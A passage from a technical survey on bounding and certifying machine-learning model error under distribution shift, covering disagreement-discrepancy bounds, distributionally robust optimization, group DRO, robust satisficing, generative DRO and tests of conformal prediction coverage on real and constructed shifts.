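$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\ \le\ \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_P(h)+\hat\Delta(h,g)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}}.$$

Suppose the source error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of source images and 20% of target images. With 10,000 images from each and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is $5+17+3.4=25.4\%$.

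The discrepancy cannot exceed the total variation distance between the source and target inputs, because "the critic disagrees with the model" is an event. An unrestricted critic could come close to that distance by copying the model on inputs that look like source data and disagreeing with it everywhere else. For the chest X-rays, the bound would then be close to 100%. Restricting the critic to simple rules makes the bound useful but requires an assumption, because the true rule might not be simple.

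This is why Rosenfeld and Garg call the bound "almost" provable. They defend the assumption by arguing that the true labels are not chosen to make a particular model fail. If every simple rule that fits the source data implies a low target error, they consider low error more likely than a complicated true rule. They also draw a case where this argument fails because a complicated boundary reverses all the target labels. The model is then always wrong, but the best linear critic implies an error of only about 50%.

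The method also assumes that one labelling rule applies to both domains. In the example with reversed X-ray diagnoses, suppose the new films have the same distribution as the source films. No critic could then find any discrepancy, and the bound would be close to the source error whether the true target error was 10% or 90%. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) adds $\lambda$ to the bound so that it holds even when the labelling rule changes, but this brings back the term that nobody can measure.

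### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, including satellite images and the tumour patches, with several training methods. Some of the shifts were natural and others constructed. Two of the training methods were domain-adversarial, which train the network to produce features that make source and target images hard to tell apart. The table shows how often the bound was at least as high as the true error, and the average difference between the two.

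| Method | Bound held, other training | Average gap, other training | Bound held, domain-adversarial | Average gap, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100% | 28 points | 100% | 19 points |
| Critic on class scores | 98.9% | 15 points | 75.0% | 9 points |
| Critic on class scores, no sampling allowance | 75.6% | 8 points | 41.7% | 6 points |
| Estimate from the model's confidence (ATC) | 30.0% | 7 points | 18.3% | 8 points |

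Without domain-adversarial training, the critic on class scores nearly matched the guaranteed 99%. This is good evidence that the assumption is reasonable for such benchmarks, although many of the results are not independent because they involve the same shift with a different training method. Small samples account for part of the 15-point gap. One target had only 68 images, so its sampling allowance alone is about 19 points.

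A simpler way to get a cautious estimate is to add a safety margin to ATC, which predicts accuracy from the share of target images on which the model is confident. Rosenfeld and Garg learned the margin from the other datasets. With one setting, the estimated error was high enough on 94.4% of shifts and had the same 15-point average gap from the true error as their critic-based bound. When the estimate was too low, though, it was too low by almost 9 points on average. Outside domain-adversarial training, the critic-based bound rarely failed, and then by only about 0.1 points.

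The failures with domain-adversarial training occur because the training directly lowers the bound, whether or not it improves accuracy. If a critic has a large discrepancy, its disagreement with the model distinguishes source images from target images, and domain-adversarial training removes such distinctions from the features. Rosenfeld and Garg identify this weakness from the theory, and a user can avoid it by checking how the model was trained.

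With target labels, one can test the assumption afterwards. Among shifts with at least 500 target images and no domain-adversarial training, Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm it with near certainty in 55.7% of cases when using features and 25.7% when using class scores, and the remaining cases were inconclusive.

### Later tests and changes to the critic

Mishra and Liu noticed that where source and target images overlap, the critic is trained to agree with the model on a source image and disagree with it on a nearly identical target image. Their method, ODD, reduces the reward for disagreeing on target images that a domain classifier misclassifies as source images. It also assumes that the model's errors in the overlapping region contribute no more to the target error than to the source error.

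On class scores without domain-adversarial training, ODD reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points. But the share of valid bounds fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, when both methods should give valid bounds 99% of the time. The failures were small, averaging about 3 points. ODD therefore estimates the error better but is less reliable as an upper bound.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a more basic problem in how the critic learns. Disagreement is either 0 or 1, so gradient-based training needs a smooth substitute. They prove that with more than two classes, minimising the original substitute can miss the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. With ten classes, for example, the resulting critic can make the bound too low by agreeing with the model on inputs up to 1.8 times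 as common in the target as in the source, where disagreeing would increase the discrepancy.

Their corrected loss penalises only the probability that the critic assigns to the model's chosen class. It found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For domain-adversarial models, it reduced the number of invalid bounds from 13 to 6. But both losses produced more invalid bounds than the guarantee allows when $\delta$ was small, so a better search for the critic did not fully solve the problem.

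Finding a larger discrepancy also makes the bound looser. In separate tests with ordinary training, the corrected method gave an error bound of 100% for corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, wildlife photographs from new cameras and all three new domains of the OfficeHome dataset, although the true errors were between 25% and 62%. The original loss did little better, with bounds of 84% to 100%. Marchant and colleagues warn against comparing individual shifts because they ran each test only once, but vacuous bounds on so many of them show that the average gap in the earlier experiments is a poor guide to new data.

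They also tested the claim that the true labels are not chosen to oppose the model, by making tiny changes to target images that raised the error without raising the bound. On a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set, altering half the images increased the error from 9% to 36%. The original bound was then 20% and the corrected one 29%, so neither is reliable under deliberate attacks.

### Hidden causes that change inputs and labels together

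Apart from deliberate attacks, the most common threat to these methods is an unrecorded variable that influences both inputs and outcomes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) shows that a change in such a variable's distribution can alter $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ at once, in which case neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the change.

Suppose a hospital records age but not frailty. A model errs on 20% of frail patients and 2% of others, whatever their age. Older patients make up 80% of the frail group and 20% of the rest. If frail patients rise from 20% of the source to 60% of the target, the share of older patients rises from 32% to 56%, and the error rises from 5.6% to 12.8%. Reweighting the source data by age predicts an error of only 7.5%, because it corrects the age mix but assumes that each age group has the same error in the target as in the source.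 Among older patients, the error rises from 11% in the source to 17% in the target because more of them are frail.

More unlabelled records with the same variables would not reveal this mistake. Recording frailty would remove it, and recording something related to frailty, such as recent falls, might reduce it. Reddy and colleagues find that variables carrying information about the hidden cause improve predictions under this kind of shift. They also give an example where an outcome rises with an input within every environment, but a model trained on the combined data predicts that it falls. A critic that learns from the source model's predictions cannot correct such an error.

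Evidence from social science suggests that adjusting for recorded differences is often not enough. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same experiments. It used each site's data to predict results at other sites, adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and political ideology. Prediction intervals that assumed covariate shift contained the actual results less often than intended, even though the sites had tried to follow the same procedures. The paper also cites a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. These studies estimated treatment effects, not model error rates, but they relied on the same assumption as importance weighting.

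Ai and Ren's worst-case allowance could cover such changes, but unlabelled data alone cannot show how large it should be. In the extreme case, only the outcomes change, so the inputs do not reveal the shift. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this case on systems that answer only when they are confident enough. Reweighting had nothing to correct because the inputs had not changed. After a 5% shift in outcomes, new labels restored the accuracy of the answers to 91.3%, but the system answered only about half as many cases. After a 10% shift, recalibration made it stop answering altogether.

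## Training a model for a lower worst case

The bounds so far apply to a model that someone has already trained. If the bound is too high, a developer can also change the model. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimise its worst-case loss instead of its average loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal Q$ for the uncertainty set. Ordinary training is the special case where the set contains only the training sample.

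### One round of training

Training alternates between an inner step, which finds the worst distribution in the set for the current model, and an outer step, which updates the model to reduce its loss on that distribution. The inner step moves examples in Sinha and colleagues' method for Wasserstein sets, and reweights them when the set is defined by an f-divergence.

For the chi-squared divergence, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, give a formula for the worst weights. It holds if the radius $\rho$ is small enough that no weight is negative. For single examples it becomes

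$$w_i=1+\sqrt\rho\,\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar\ell$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses. The table applies it to four invented losses at a radius of 0.5.

| Example | Loss | Weight | Share of the update | Loss after the update | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 15% | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 | 1.00 |
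| D | 1.0 | 2.2 | 55% | 0.7 | 2.13 |

The average loss is 0.40, and the worst-case weighted average is 0.65. The outer step holds the weights fixed and follows the gradient of the weighted loss, so example D contributes more than the other three combined. If the losses then change as shown, the average stays at 0.40 but the worst case falls to 0.53. The next round starts from the new weights.

The worst-case loss fell because the losses became more equal. Since the worst-case loss over a small chi-squared set is $\bar\ell+\sqrt\rho\,\sigma$, DRO amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the standard deviation of the loss. Zhou and Liu therefore suggest adding the variance to the training objective as a regulariser.

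Hu and colleagues note that several earlier papers shrink the radius in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. With $\rho=1/n$ and 10,000 examples, the penalty is only a hundredth of the standard deviation. A set that small guards against an unrepresentative sample, but not against the change in data when a model is used at a new hospital.

### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

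Hu and colleagues prove that f-divergence DRO for classification can produce the same classifier as ordinary training. The worst-case error over an f-divergence set depends only on the source error and rises with it until the worst-case error reaches 100%, so the model with the lowest source error also has the lowest worst-case error.

At a chi-squared radius of 0.1, for example, a model with 5% source error has a worst-case error of 11.9%, and a model with 6% has 13.5%. DRO would select the model with 5% error regardless of which examples it got wrong, because the adversary can weight each example separately.

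In practice, developers train on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues extend the result to common substitutes under two sets of conditions:

- **Unlimited data and an unrestricted model.** If $f$ is differentiable, at least one DRO solution makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the source distribution.
- **Finite data and a restricted model with one numerical output, such as a neural network for two classes.** Any point where DRO training settles is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, meaning one whose slope is multiplied by a factor that never decreases as the loss grows.

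In the example with four losses, multiplying D's gradient by 2.2 and A's by 0.4 has the same effect as replacing the loss function with one that rises faster for bad mistakes. Under a mild condition, which KL sets always meet, the goal of minimising this new loss is still the best classifier on the source. The model just becomes more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples.

Under the finite-data result, the two methods can still return different classifiers, because a steeper loss can move the decision boundary of a simple model. In regression, the training loss is usually also the loss that matters in use, and when it is, DRO can still lower the worst case, although outliers remain a problem.

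Linear classifiers trained using DRO with a KL radius of 0.5 had a higher average test error than ordinarily trained ones on all eight datasets tested, by 0.1 to 5.6 percentage points. The first result implies that their worst-case error rates over an f-divergence set were also higher.

### Restricting the shift to known groups

To make DRO useful for classification, Hu and colleagues require the adversary to give all examples in a group the same weight. Users choose the groups based on what they expect to change, such as class frequencies or the time and place of data collection. With a small chi-squared set, the penalty depends on how much the average loss varies between groups, so a model that fails on one group has a higher worst-case loss than one with the same average loss whose mistakes are spread evenly.

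The benefit varied between datasets. With classes as groups, the worst-case error on the Adult census data fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. On the satimage dataset, the worst-case error did not improve and the ordinary error rose from 25.2% to 32.2%.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied group DRO to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Group DRO needs no radius because its uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of the known groups. A mixture's average loss cannot exceed the highest average loss among its groups, so the worst case is the group with the highest average loss.

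The experiments used tasks in which an irrelevant attribute usually predicts the label. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird against land. The other tasks were identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA) and judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it (MultiNLI).

At first, group DRO made little difference on two of the three tasks. The networks had almost no training loss in any group, so reweighting the groups had little effect. Worst-group test accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with or without group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues describe the results as similar on all three tasks, but they report an improvement from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds.

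Group DRO worked much better with strong regularisation, which kept the networks from fitting the data perfectly. Stopping training early helped on all three tasks, and penalising large parameters at 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength helped on the two image tasks. Regularisation without group DRO was harmful on Waterbirds, where early stopping reduced the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training to 6.7%.

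The table compares the version of each method with the highest worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: average accuracy | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average accuracy | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

These gains are large, but training requires a group label for every example, and someone must know in advance which attribute matters. The trained model does not need the labels to make predictions.

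Small groups also remain hard to learn. In one regularised model for Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. This heuristic gives small groups more influence but does not bound their true loss.

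A certificate for the trained model needs separate test data from every group. Suppose there are four groups and the smallest has 56 test examples. At 99% confidence for all four together, Hoeffding's inequality adds 23 percentage points to that group's observed error. The certificate covers only changes in the proportions of the groups, not changes within a group, such as a new kind of background.

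### Gains on tabular data

DRO has a weaker record on tabular data, which makes up much of what hospitals, lenders and public agencies use. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks with shifts such as new regions, schools or types of insurance. The methods included group DRO and DRO with chi-squared and CVaR sets, which cover unlabelled groups.

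No method consistently beat standard decision-tree models such as XGBoost. The best tree baseline lost between 1.3 and 34.5 percentage points of accuracy under the shifts. Robust training tended to narrow such gaps by lowering source accuracy rather than raising target accuracy. Across all models and tasks, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81, so improving source accuracy was often a good way to improve target accuracy.

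The comparison is a limited test of DRO. The DRO methods trained simple neural networks, so the type of model could explain a difference from XGBoost. Gardner and colleagues tried combining robust training with better networks and saw no qualitative change, but they call this check preliminary. They also chose each method's settings by accuracy on source data, which may favour less robust versions. Each task measures accuracy on one target, whereas DRO aims to reduce the loss on the worst target in a set.

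Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found larger gains in a newer comparison, *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*. They predicted which customers of a US online retailer would stop buying, training on customers who joined before a "buy one, get two free" promotion and testing on later ones. They also predicted deaths in intensive care, training on three regions of the United States and testing on the fourth.

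Their own version of DRO allows for changes in both the inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes. It estimates plausible changes in that relation from differences between the training domains (regions or periods). The table gives the average AUC on the new data.

| Training method | Customer loss | Deaths in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.659 | 0.852 |
| Group DRO | 0.670 | 0.868 |
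| Duan and colleagues' DRO | 0.689 | 0.914 |

All three methods used the same type of neural network within each task, so the comparison isolates the effect of training better than TableShift does. Stronger baselines could reduce the advantage. Elsewhere in the paper, an ordinary XGBoost model scores 0.686 on the later customers, close to the best result in the table. The figures may not be directly comparable, because the ordinary neural network scores 0.676 in one analysis and 0.659 in the other.

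Duan and colleagues present their method as an illustration and do not prove a new bound. They warn that the method's performance may still fall if the real shift is larger than the differences between the training domains.

### Setting a performance target instead of a radius

Robust satisficing is an alternative for users who can state an acceptable loss but not a plausible radius. The user chooses a reference loss $\tau$, and training looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that, for every distribution $Q$,

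$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta]\ \le\ \tau+k\,W(\hat P,Q).$$

Here $\hat P$ is the training sample and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. The loss may exceed $\tau$, but only in proportion to the size of the shift. A less demanding target generally allows a smaller $k$, which makes the model less sensitive to shift.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare this approach with Wasserstein DRO. They bound a model's excess loss on the target, which is how much worse it does there than the best available model. Each bound has a term that depends on the shift. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, $D$ the distance from source to target and $r$ the DRO radius, these terms are:

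- $L\,D$ for ordinary training
- $L\max(0,\,D-r)$ for DRO, because only the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the set counts
- $k\,D$ for robust satisficing, where $k$ is smaller than $L$.

The table shows the terms for invented values of $L=1$, $r=10$ and $k=0.4$.

| Distance to the target | Ordinary training | DRO | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
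| 20 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 16 |

DRO has the smaller shift term when the radius covers the shift. If the radius is much too small, the uncovered distance counts in full, and robust satisficing has the smaller shift term. The radius can also be too large, because both robust methods add a penalty, omitted from the table, that grows with the amount of protection. At a distance of 5, increasing the radius from 10 to 20 would increase the penalty without reducing the shift term.

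Li, Mao and colleagues conclude that DRO is better when users know the size of the shift but not its direction, since they can set the radius to that size. If users know the direction but greatly underestimate the size, robust satisficing can have the tighter bound. Li, Mao and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that reliable learning is generally impossible when both are unknown.

One example applies robust satisficing and DRO to a network of warehouses where demand is forecast to rise by an uncertain amount. Both methods increase advance orders of stock, which reduces later emergency orders and transfers between warehouses. Robust satisficing costs less in total than DRO when advance orders are cheap and the forecast is far too low. This advantage shrinks as advance orders become more expensive, and DRO costs less if the forecast is too high.

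The theoretical comparison is between upper bounds, and a tighter bound does not prove a lower loss. Li, Mao and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Wang and others that the two methods produce the same model for certain convex problems, given a suitable radius and a suitable target. In those cases, the practical difference is whether a radius or a target is easier to choose.

### Keeping the worst case plausible

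A Wasserstein set can contain images that no camera would produce, and training against them may waste the model's capacity. Generative DRO is meant to avoid this by considering only distributions that a generative model can produce. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data and can then generate new examples from pure noise. The uncertainty set contains every version of the generator whose training loss on the source data is at most a budget $\varepsilon$.

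Each round of training has three steps:

1. Adjust the generator so that its examples raise the predictor's loss, with a penalty that grows whenever the generator's own training loss exceeds $\varepsilon$.
2. Generate a dataset from the adjusted generator.
3. Update the predictor to reduce its loss on that dataset.

Wen and Yang tested the method on forecasts of renewable electricity, using data that differed from the training data. The average squared error was 0.0163, compared with 0.0288 for KL DRO, 0.0342 for Wasserstein DRO and 0.0450 for ordinary training. The highest error on any test dataset was 0.0509, compared with 0.0946 for ordinary training. Forecasting electricity is a regression task here, so Hu and colleagues' argument against DRO for classification does not apply. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) extends the approach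 to other generators and to image classification.

Their theory limits how far the generated data can be from the source. If $Q_\theta$ is the generator's distribution and $J(\theta)$ its reconstruction loss, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q_\theta)\ \le\ J(\theta)+R+C,$$

where $R$ and $C$ do not depend on the generator's adjustable parameters. An ordinary KL set limits $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ and so excludes new outcomes. Reversing the order allows them, but says little about whether they are realistic. If a tenth of the target consists of arbitrary new data and the rest matches the source, $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ is only $-\ln 0.9=0.105$. Whether the worst case is plausible therefore depends mainly on the generator.

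If the generator is imperfect, the guarantee may not cover every realistic shift. The inequality shows that every distribution in the set is close to the source, but not that the set contains every realistic distribution close to the source. If the generator cannot produce images like those from a new scanner, the set may exclude that scanner's distribution, and a low worst-case loss over the set would then not imply a low loss on that scanner's images.

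The search for the worst generator also introduces error. Wen and Yang prove that, under their assumptions, the average loss found by the search approaches the maximum as the number of steps grows. After a finite number of steps, that loss can still be below the maximum, so it is not a valid upper bound. An f-divergence certificate computed from the dual form avoids this problem.

Adding a margin to the error bound could in principle restore the guarantee. If the true target is within total variation distance $\eta$ of some distribution in the set, the error on the target is at most $\eta$ plus any proven upper bound on the worst-case error over the set. For example, $\eta=0.05$ adds 5 percentage points. But $\eta$ depends on how far the unseen target is from the distributions the generator produces, and an analyst cannot determine that from source data alone.

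## Testing the guarantee on real shifts

Once a new hospital supplies labelled data, an analyst can check whether a certificate held there. This tests the assumptions behind the proof, for example that the target distribution lies in the uncertainty set and that the source sample is representative. It does not test the mathematics, because a correct proof already covers every distribution in the set.

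### A fair test

The analyst must fix the radius before seeing any target labels. An analyst who has already seen them can nearly always find a radius at which the bound holds, so success would show very little. Once the labels arrive, the analyst should report whether the bound held, whether the target distribution lay in the set, and how far the bound was from the measured result.

| | Target in the set | Target outside the set |
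|---|---|---|
| **Bound held** | The guarantee worked. A wide margin suggests that a smaller set might have been enough. | The theorem does not explain the success. The shift may have barely affected the model, or another allowance may have covered it. |
| **Bound failed** | An assumption was wrong, or the sample was unlucky. | The radius was too small. |

A vacuous bound always holds, so the report should also give the share of vacuous results.

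For images, it is often impossible to establish whether the target lay in the set, since samples give only a lower bound on most distances. Checking is easier for a set of score distributions, because a score is a single number and its distribution on the target can be found from the labels.

A test also needs many targets. If a bound holds at all of 20 independently chosen hospitals, the true failure rate across hospitals could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Testing ten models at one hospital covers only one target, because all ten face the same shift.

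### Constructed shifts with known distances

Experimenters who create a shift themselves can often calculate its size. For example, Weber and colleagues drew 100,000 random label shifts, for which the class frequencies alone determine the Hellinger distance. The theorem guarantees that the bound holds for such shifts, so the informative result is the gap between the losses and the bound.

Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst case. Suppose an experimenter draws the frequencies of ten classes uniformly from all possible combinations. The chance that a given class makes up more than half of the data is 1 in 512, and the chance that it makes up more than 90% is one in a billion. If the model does badly on only one class, 100,000 draws will almost certainly miss the most damaging distributions.

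Weber and colleagues also mixed the two colourings of Colored MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which colour is related to the label. Mixing keeps the target close to the source. If 20% of the target comes from the other colouring, its Hellinger distance from the source is at most 0.33, however different the two colourings are. Data from a new hospital has no such limit on its distance from the source.

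The distance between the old and new inputs can also be a misleading guide to coverage. In a simulation by Cauchois and colleagues, ten normally distributed inputs predict an outcome, and the shift moves the mean of one input by two standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence between the old and new inputs is $e^4-1$, or about 54. When the model is correct, its errors are only random noise, so the distribution of scores does not change and ordinary prediction sets keep their coverage. As the model becomes less accurate, ordinary sets lose coverage, while the robust sets keep it over a fairly wide range of misspecification.

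The regression tests show the same difference. Average coverage stayed above the target on the aerofoil data and four other datasets, although the reported divergence exceeded the radius of 0.01. On those four, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.05. The distance between the scores may have been smaller than 0.01, in which case the theorem would apply, but coverage results alone cannot confirm this.

### Corrupted photographs

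Long and colleagues ran a larger test on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs. They used Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog, each at five severity levels. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated on 1,000 clean photographs and tested on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. The target was 90% coverage for at least 90% of calibration samples.

Under Gaussian noise, the average coverage of split conformal prediction fell from 87% at the lowest severity to 50% at the highest. The table compares it with five methods that allow for shift, using motion blur at the lowest severity. Scores lie between 0 and 1. In the Wasserstein rows, every score may move by up to 0.008. In the Lévy-Prokhorov rows, every score may move by up to 0.002, and 2% of scores may change arbitrarily.

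| Method | Average coverage | Calibration samples with at least 90% coverage | Median classes per set | Trials that returned all 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Wasserstein, conformal | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Wasserstein, DRO | 91.8% | 73% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, average coverage only | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, conformal | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
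| Lévy-Prokhorov, DRO | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

For most methods, the sets are small enough to be useful, since a set of 6.8 classes out of 1,000 still excludes nearly every answer. But this part of the experiment is not a fair test of the radius, because Long and colleagues chose the Lévy-Prokhorov allowances so that the version guaranteeing only average coverage would reach 90% at the lowest severity. Its 90.7% coverage in the table therefore results from this tuning, and an analyst without labelled corrupted photographs could not have made the same choice.

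The higher severities are more informative because the allowances stayed the same. The conformal Lévy-Prokhorov method still met its target at the second severity for all three corruptions, then got worse as the corruption increased. The DRO version deteriorated more slowly and reached 90% coverage in about 40% of trials at the highest severity, but it did so by returning every class. It would look like the most robust method if we counted only whether the bound held.

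The size of the sets also depends on how an analyst divides the allowance. At the second severity, letting every score move further made the sets grow quickly, while letting a larger share of scores change arbitrarily had a milder effect. As in the tests without shift, adding a fixed amount to the threshold can push it past the maximum score of 1.

### When the bound holds outside its set

In a second experiment with the nuScenes driving data, the guarantee held although the target lay outside the set. The model assumes that each road user will keep moving at the same speed in the same direction. Long and colleagues calibrated the prediction circle on road users who went straight and tested it on those who turned. The 90th percentile of the error rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres, and the coverage of split conformal prediction fell to 66.9%.

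One of the corrected methods allowed every error to grow by up to 8 metres. Its coverage averaged 91.8% and was at least 90% for 96.6% of calibration samples, even though the distribution of turning road users was outside the chosen set. The 90th percentile of the errors moved by 9.5 metres, and no percentile can move by more than 8 metres within a $W_\infty$ set of radius 8.

The bound held because the method included an allowance for having only 1,000 calibration examples. That allowance raised the source threshold to about 23.1 metres, and adding 8 gave a circle with a radius of 31.1 metres, slightly more than the 29.7 needed. With unlimited calibration data, the circle's radius would have been $20.2+8=28.2$ metres, and coverage would have fallen below 90%, showing that 8 metres was too little to add.

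The paper's language-model experiment involved no shift. Long and colleagues pooled 14,042 exam questions on 57 academic subjects and drew both the calibration and test questions at random from the pool. The results therefore do not show how the sets would perform on a new subject. Measuring that would require calibrating on some subjects and testing on others.

### New versions of familiar datasets

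Cauchois and colleagues came closer to a fair test on a natural shift. They used new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that Recht, Roelofs and others had collected by following the original procedures as carefully as they could. The accuracy of published models still fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and by more than 11% on the new ImageNet images. Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on 70% of each original dataset and calibrated on the rest. They chose the radius without using target labels, by searching the calibration data for regions where the model did badly.

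| New test set | Images | Target coverage | Coverage of split conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 95% | 88% |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 90% | 80% |

On new ImageNet images, ordinary prediction sets missed the right answer twice as often as intended, even though the people who collected the images were trying to avoid a shift. Cauchois and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the radius, and the robust sets had higher coverage under all of them. The researchers describe these sets as not substantially larger than the ordinary ones. They found the agreement notable because each method assumes a structure for the shift that the new images are unlikely to have.

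The coverage figures also imply a minimum shift in the scores. On ImageNet, the probability that a score falls below the threshold dropped from 90% to 80%, so the total variation distance between the old and new scores is at least 0.10, ignoring sampling and rounding error. A prediction set that guards against every shift within that distance can guarantee 90% coverage only by including every class. The same drop implies a chi-squared divergence of at least 0.11, defined without the factor of one half. To guarantee 90% coverage for every shift within that divergence, a prediction set needs only the 96.3% quantile of the source scores as its threshold. For the new CIFAR-10 images, the minimum divergence is 0.10, and guaranteeing 95% coverage requires the 98.7% quantile.

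These radii are minimums calculated with hindsight, and the full score distributions may be further apart. But they show that a set of score distributions can include a natural shift of this size and still give a useful guarantee, if the divergence suits the task. Total variation gives a vacuous guarantee even for a careful repetition of the same data collection.

Some natural shifts hardly affect the scores. When Long and colleagues calibrated their driving predictions on Boston and tested them on Singapore, the 90th percentile of the error was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. The streets look different, and Singapore drives on the left, but the simple model uses neither fact. A domain classifier would probably separate images of the two cities easily and imply a very large distance between them.

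### What changes in tabular data

For tabular data, the most important question is how much of a shift the recorded variables explain. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong, 2023) introduced a testbed called WhyShift and studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets. It found that conditional shifts were the most common kind. A certificate that assumes covariate shift would not cover them.

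Jin and colleagues agree that conditional shift often accounts for most of the change in a result, but they argue that this does not make it the larger disturbance to the data. To separate the two, let $\phi$ be a quantity whose average matters, such as a model's loss, and let $\phi_P(X)$ be its average in the source for people with recorded characteristics $X$. The change in the average has two parts:

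$$\mathbb E_Q[\phi]-\mathbb E_P[\phi]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[\phi_P(X)]-\mathbb E_P[\phi_P(X)]}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[\phi-\phi_P(X)]}_{\text{conditional shift}}.$$

In the earlier invented example of a hospital that records age but not frailty, the model's error rose from 5.6% to 12.8%. The change in the age mix explains 1.9 points of this rise, and the change in frailty at each age explains the other 5.3. Measured this way, the conditional shift adds nearly three times as much error as the change in the age mix.

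But the two parts differ greatly in scale, because age predicts the model's errors poorly. The expected error for a patient's age has a standard deviation of 3.7 points across patients, while the difference between a patient's actual result (right or wrong) and the average for that age has a standard deviation of 22.7 points. A small disturbance to the second part can therefore change the average error more than a large change in the age mix.

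Jin and colleagues therefore divide the conditional shift by its source standard deviation:

$$t_{Y\mid X}=\frac{\big|\mathbb E_Q[\phi-\phi_P(X)]\big|}{\mathrm{sd}_P(\phi-\phi_P(X))}.$$

They could divide the covariate shift in the same way, but the result becomes unstable when the recorded variables explain almost nothing and the standard deviation is close to zero. Instead, they measure how far the average of each of the $L$ recorded variables has moved, in standard deviations, and combine the results:

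$$t_X=\sqrt{\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{\big(\mathbb E_Q[X_j]-\mathbb E_P[X_j]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(X_j)}}.$$

In the frailty example, $t_X=0.51$ and $t_{Y\mid X}=0.23$. The conditional shift now looks less than half as large as the covariate shift, even though it caused most of the additional errors.

### Predicting the conditional shift

This change of scale is useful because unlabelled target data are enough to estimate $t_X$. If $t_{Y\mid X}$ is usually no larger than $t_X$, that estimate usually bounds the part of the shift that can't be measured without labels. Jin and colleagues tested this on the 680 replication studies described earlier, which examined 25 hypotheses in psychology and related fields.

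The Pipeline project's organisers invited laboratories with access to participants among whom they expected the original finding to hold, while the 36 sites in Many Labs 1 volunteered without any such condition. Together, the projects include both sites selected for their similarity and a more haphazard collection.

For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues took every ordered pair of sites, about 20,000 pairs in all, and calculated a 95% prediction interval for the second site's result from the first site's data. Many of these pairs share a site, so they provide much less evidence than 20,000 independent pairs would.

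| Assumption behind the interval | Coverage, with a target of 95% | Width |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Too low | Allows only for sampling error |
| Covariate shift only | Too low, sometimes lower than with no adjustment | Allows only for sampling error after reweighting |
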